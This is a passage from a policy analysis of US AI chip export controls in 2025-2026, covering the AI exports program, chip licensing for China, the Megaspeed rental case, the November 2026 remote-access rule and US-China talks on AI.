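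The United States and nine partners have since signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it came with a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and that it was unclear how the commitments would be financed and monitored. Even if the $250 million fund is financed, it will be small for an industry where a single large data center costs billions.

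### Would the deals happen anyway?

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and co-author Tawil accept the goal of the exports program but not its design. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, written while the call for proposals was open, they argue that the program risks "mostly claiming credit" for sales American companies would have made anyway. They think federal support should go to deals that need it, in large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers. Their example of failure is 5G, where Chinese companies built much of the developing world's telephone infrastructure before Washington had an alternative to offer.

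Their main complaint is that Commerce left the strategy to the applicants. It published no list of priority countries, didn't define "national interest", and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. They also point out that the first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers.

This criticism is slightly unfair, because the call for proposals states a preference close to the test the critics want. Commerce wrote that a proposal would generally be stronger if it targeted a market with proven demand where American help could affect a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. But an applicant who ignores this preference can still win a place.

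The evidence since then mostly supports the critics. Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it hardly needed an introduction to the market. American companies also accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States as of 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. (The two critiques aren't fully independent, since the Institute for Progress lists its report on Winter-Levy's author page.)

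Endorsing a sale that was going to happen anyway still takes up officials' limited time, and moving a license application to the front of the queue delays the others. Priority is also worth less to each company when 33 consortia have it.

Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that choosing only deals that need help is risky, because a project that private investors won't fund may be a bad project. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled. It recommends smaller projects where demand is uncertain, and wants the government to measure how much customers use a data center instead of announcing how much it cost.

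CNAS (2025) had given Commerce similar advice before the call for proposals, urging it to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market wouldn't deliver, and to let companies offer parts of the stack. The second route allows such partial offers. It could also help Commerce decide where public money is needed, because officials looking at a real deal can ask what is blocking it.

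### Buyers who don't want to depend on Washington

Many governments want American AI without depending on the United States for it. France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, then moved to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data. Winter-Levy and Tawil think a federally branded package makes this problem worse because it ties the companies to the administration. The Institute for Progress thinks Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to keep both Washington and Beijing as options. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS say countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026).

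The administration responds that its packages give buyers sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The claim has some merit, since a buyer can choose individual layers, work with local partners and sometimes include its own national champion. But in the same press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the program would ensure "the future of AI is led by the United States", which is unlikely to reassure a government worried about American control.

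Technical measures can solve only part of the problem. The Institute for Progress recommends data centers inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer processes it. These would help with a worry like France's, that foreigners might read its data, but would do much less for a government that fears being cut off. The institute also prefers American-run cloud services for countries that aren't close allies, partly because the operator can revoke access if chips are misused. That makes the exports safer for Washington, but it leaves a government that fears a cutoff exposed to one.

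### Too few officials and too little money

The program also depends on people and money that the government may not have. The Institute for Progress warns that American agencies lack the diplomatic and technical staff to make deals in every market. It estimates that the two main lenders, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. This money also has to cover roads, power plants and everything else the lenders finance. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026.

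Federal funding is therefore too small to change these companies' overall behavior, but it could decide particular deals. An investor might enter a risky country if insured against expropriation, and a loan guarantee can make an American bid cheaper than a subsidized Chinese one. This is another reason to concentrate the money on a few contested markets, but Commerce has not limited the number of packages or target countries.

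### Sales so far

No sale under the program appears to have been announced by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that the program has failed, because the first consortia had been on the program's menu for less than three weeks and large data center contracts take much longer.

Meanwhile, the administration kept negotiating directly with governments. On 23 November, a week after naming the consortia, it agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the chips at tens of billions of dollars and links the deal to the president's May 2025 visit, but does not mention the exports program. Qatar must meet security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

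The total is several times Qatar's ordinary allocation under the Framework, though approved operators could have brought in more chips. The new deal also relies on American operators. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-run data centers in Qatar.

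## May 2025 to December 2026: chip sales to China and the return of country licensing

The consortia and the Qatar deal were for friendly countries. BIS had restricted chip sales to China since 2022 under controls that did not depend on the Framework. When the administration dropped the Framework in May 2025, BIS still had a policy of presuming denial for license applications to export any chip above the October 2023 limits to China.

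A month earlier, in April 2025, the administration had also stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip below those limits, by telling the company that it needed a license. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, or 15 percent of the H100's. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the license requirement, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

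The administration reversed itself in July and promised to grant licenses. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement was legally questionable, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licenses. It also raised little money. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

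### The H200

President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, and in December he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

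EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States. Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, so sending them through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional problem with a tax on exports.

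From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released these normally confidential records on 19 November 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent, Alibaba and two smaller buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

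Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. The records, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost around $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved. The sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

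Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, but she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). As of early December 2026, BIS could still license H200 sales, but Nvidia wasn't making them.

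### Dependence or computing power?

The administration argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted". Most AI developers write programs with Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. Each sale Nvidia makes in China also deprives Huawei of revenue it needs to develop better chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a commercial version of the argument in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market.

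Opponents in Congress and at think tanks replied that China is short of computing power and that the sales reduce the shortage. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Within a year, BIS had approved the sale of more than four times as many. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's output in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

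More recently, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests that Chinese developers would struggle to match the largest American training runs, but it doesn't measure the gap in total computing capacity between the two countries, since China could have many medium-sized sites.

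The opponents have the better argument, mainly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even when Washington had permitted the sales. Those companies can become dependent on American chips only if Beijing lets them. A government that wants to replace American chips can allow imports while its own chips are scarce and restrict them later. The United States would then have supplied computing power when China most needed it and gained little lasting influence.

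Still, a ban on sales does less than it seems to if Chinese companies can rent the same chips elsewhere.

### Megaspeed and the rental market

For years, renting chips remotely was generally legal. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use thousands of H100s in Malaysia even if it couldn't buy them.

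Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Shipping the chips to China without a license was already a crime, so only the rentals required a new rule.

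Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents then inspected a site in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives this timeline and reports that senior House Democrats have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

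Huang resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, and days later BIS released a rule on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. The affair probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The rule is 132 pages long, lawyers had been expecting something like it, and the House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

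BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is unusual because writing export controls is BIS's job, and BIS did not explain it. The White House may have wanted other officials in charge while Commerce faced questions about the Megaspeed inquiry. The administration may also have wanted to fit the rule into its wider negotiations with China.

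### The rule of November 2026

BIS set out the new controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule controls the chips according to who will use them, but it still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export.

An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP in aggregate to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit in H100s is:

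12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The restrictions depend on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be anywhere outside the United States. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located", although Johnson describes the restrictions as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

If a data center company in Norway buys 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, a seller that knows about the plan needs a license to ship the chips. If the company finds the Chinese customer only after delivery, the company must get the license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that an owner needs the license even if it had no part in the original sale.

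The threshold is low enough that the rule also affects Chinese companies that rent chips to run models or adapt existing ones. At the typical training speed used earlier for the Framework's limits, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it doesn't consider them the same security threat.

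BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to work as one. This stops a Chinese developer from splitting a large training run among several connected buildings, but it may not stop one from renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training a single large model but could work well for serving a finished one.

Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so the data centers depend on how quickly BIS decides. BIS reviews the applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. It also made claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 advice would have good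 reason to contest them.

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add others. Sales to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent don't need this license if the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, although the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to both.

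BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories. It presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, and it now accepts fewer ways of showing this when the chip's designer is in a country subject to licensing. The change is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made abroad.

### The repeal of the Framework

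The same rule formally repealed most of the Framework, 18 months after the May 2025 announcement. Until then, exporters had only BIS's promise not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had also been unsure whether parts of the Framework that restated older guidance still applied.

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, the new control on data centers would not cover many of Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips.

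Some examples show how the two designs differ:

| Transaction | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Polish company buys 100,000 H100s for its own use | Needs approval as a data center operator, because Poland's ordinary allocation is about 50,000 | No license |
| A Brazilian company buys 5,000 H100s | License, with approval presumed until Brazil reaches its allocation | License, with no published allocation |
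| A German company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No license for the chips, since 1,000 are too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time | License for the chips |
| An American developer sends the weights of its best closed model to a Mexican customer | License, with denial presumed | No license specifically for model weights |

Unlike the Framework, the new rule isn't meant to influence where companies train the most advanced models. A Polish or Indian company can build a data center of any size if it doesn't serve too many Chinese customers, which removes the main complaint of governments outside the Framework's allied group.

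The drawback is that BIS has gone back to a partial list of countries, which smugglers can get around as easily as BIS feared in 2025. The limit on rentals is harder to avoid because it applies worldwide. But it depends on sellers and operators finding out who their customers really are, and a Chinese company can hide behind a chain of shell companies. BIS now requires sellers and operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership, whereas its May 2025 guidance only recommended extra scrutiny.

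The rule also fits poorly with the H200 policy. The administration restricted rentals after it had already approved large sales. If the 879,000 approved chips were all as powerful as an H200, they would total about 14 billion TPP, over a thousand times the limit for a data center abroad. Washington can order an operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer, but it can't switch off a chip in Shanghai. This is a reason to allow supervised rentals instead of sales, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in 2025.

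### Responses

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. This was literally true because Nvidia had newer chips than the H200. But three days later, Mast's records showed how many H200s BIS had been willing to let China buy.

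Other lawmakers wanted more, and on 12 November a group of senators had urged Commerce to deal with remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule does little about the subsidiaries, because one with a data center in Virginia can buy chips without anyone exporting them. The senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's.

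Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The five countries have reason to feel unfairly treated. BIS put Malaysia on the list even though it had required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Beijing called the new controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes.

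President Trump then described a much stricter policy than the one BIS had published. At a White House briefing on 20 November, EconoTimes reported, he said the administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them abroad, gave no details, and said he hadn't briefed his officials. Three days later Commerce announced the Qatar deal, so the remark does not appear to have changed policy.

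### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments were also talking about the dangers of AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November.

Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he didn't say what these would be. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Both phrases are broad enough to fit almost any policy, including the export controls Beijing objects to.

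Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific commitment, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If both sides meant it, this would go further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the 2024 agreement in their official accounts of that meeting. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), none of the written statements released after the Shenzhen talks included the commitment Bessent described.
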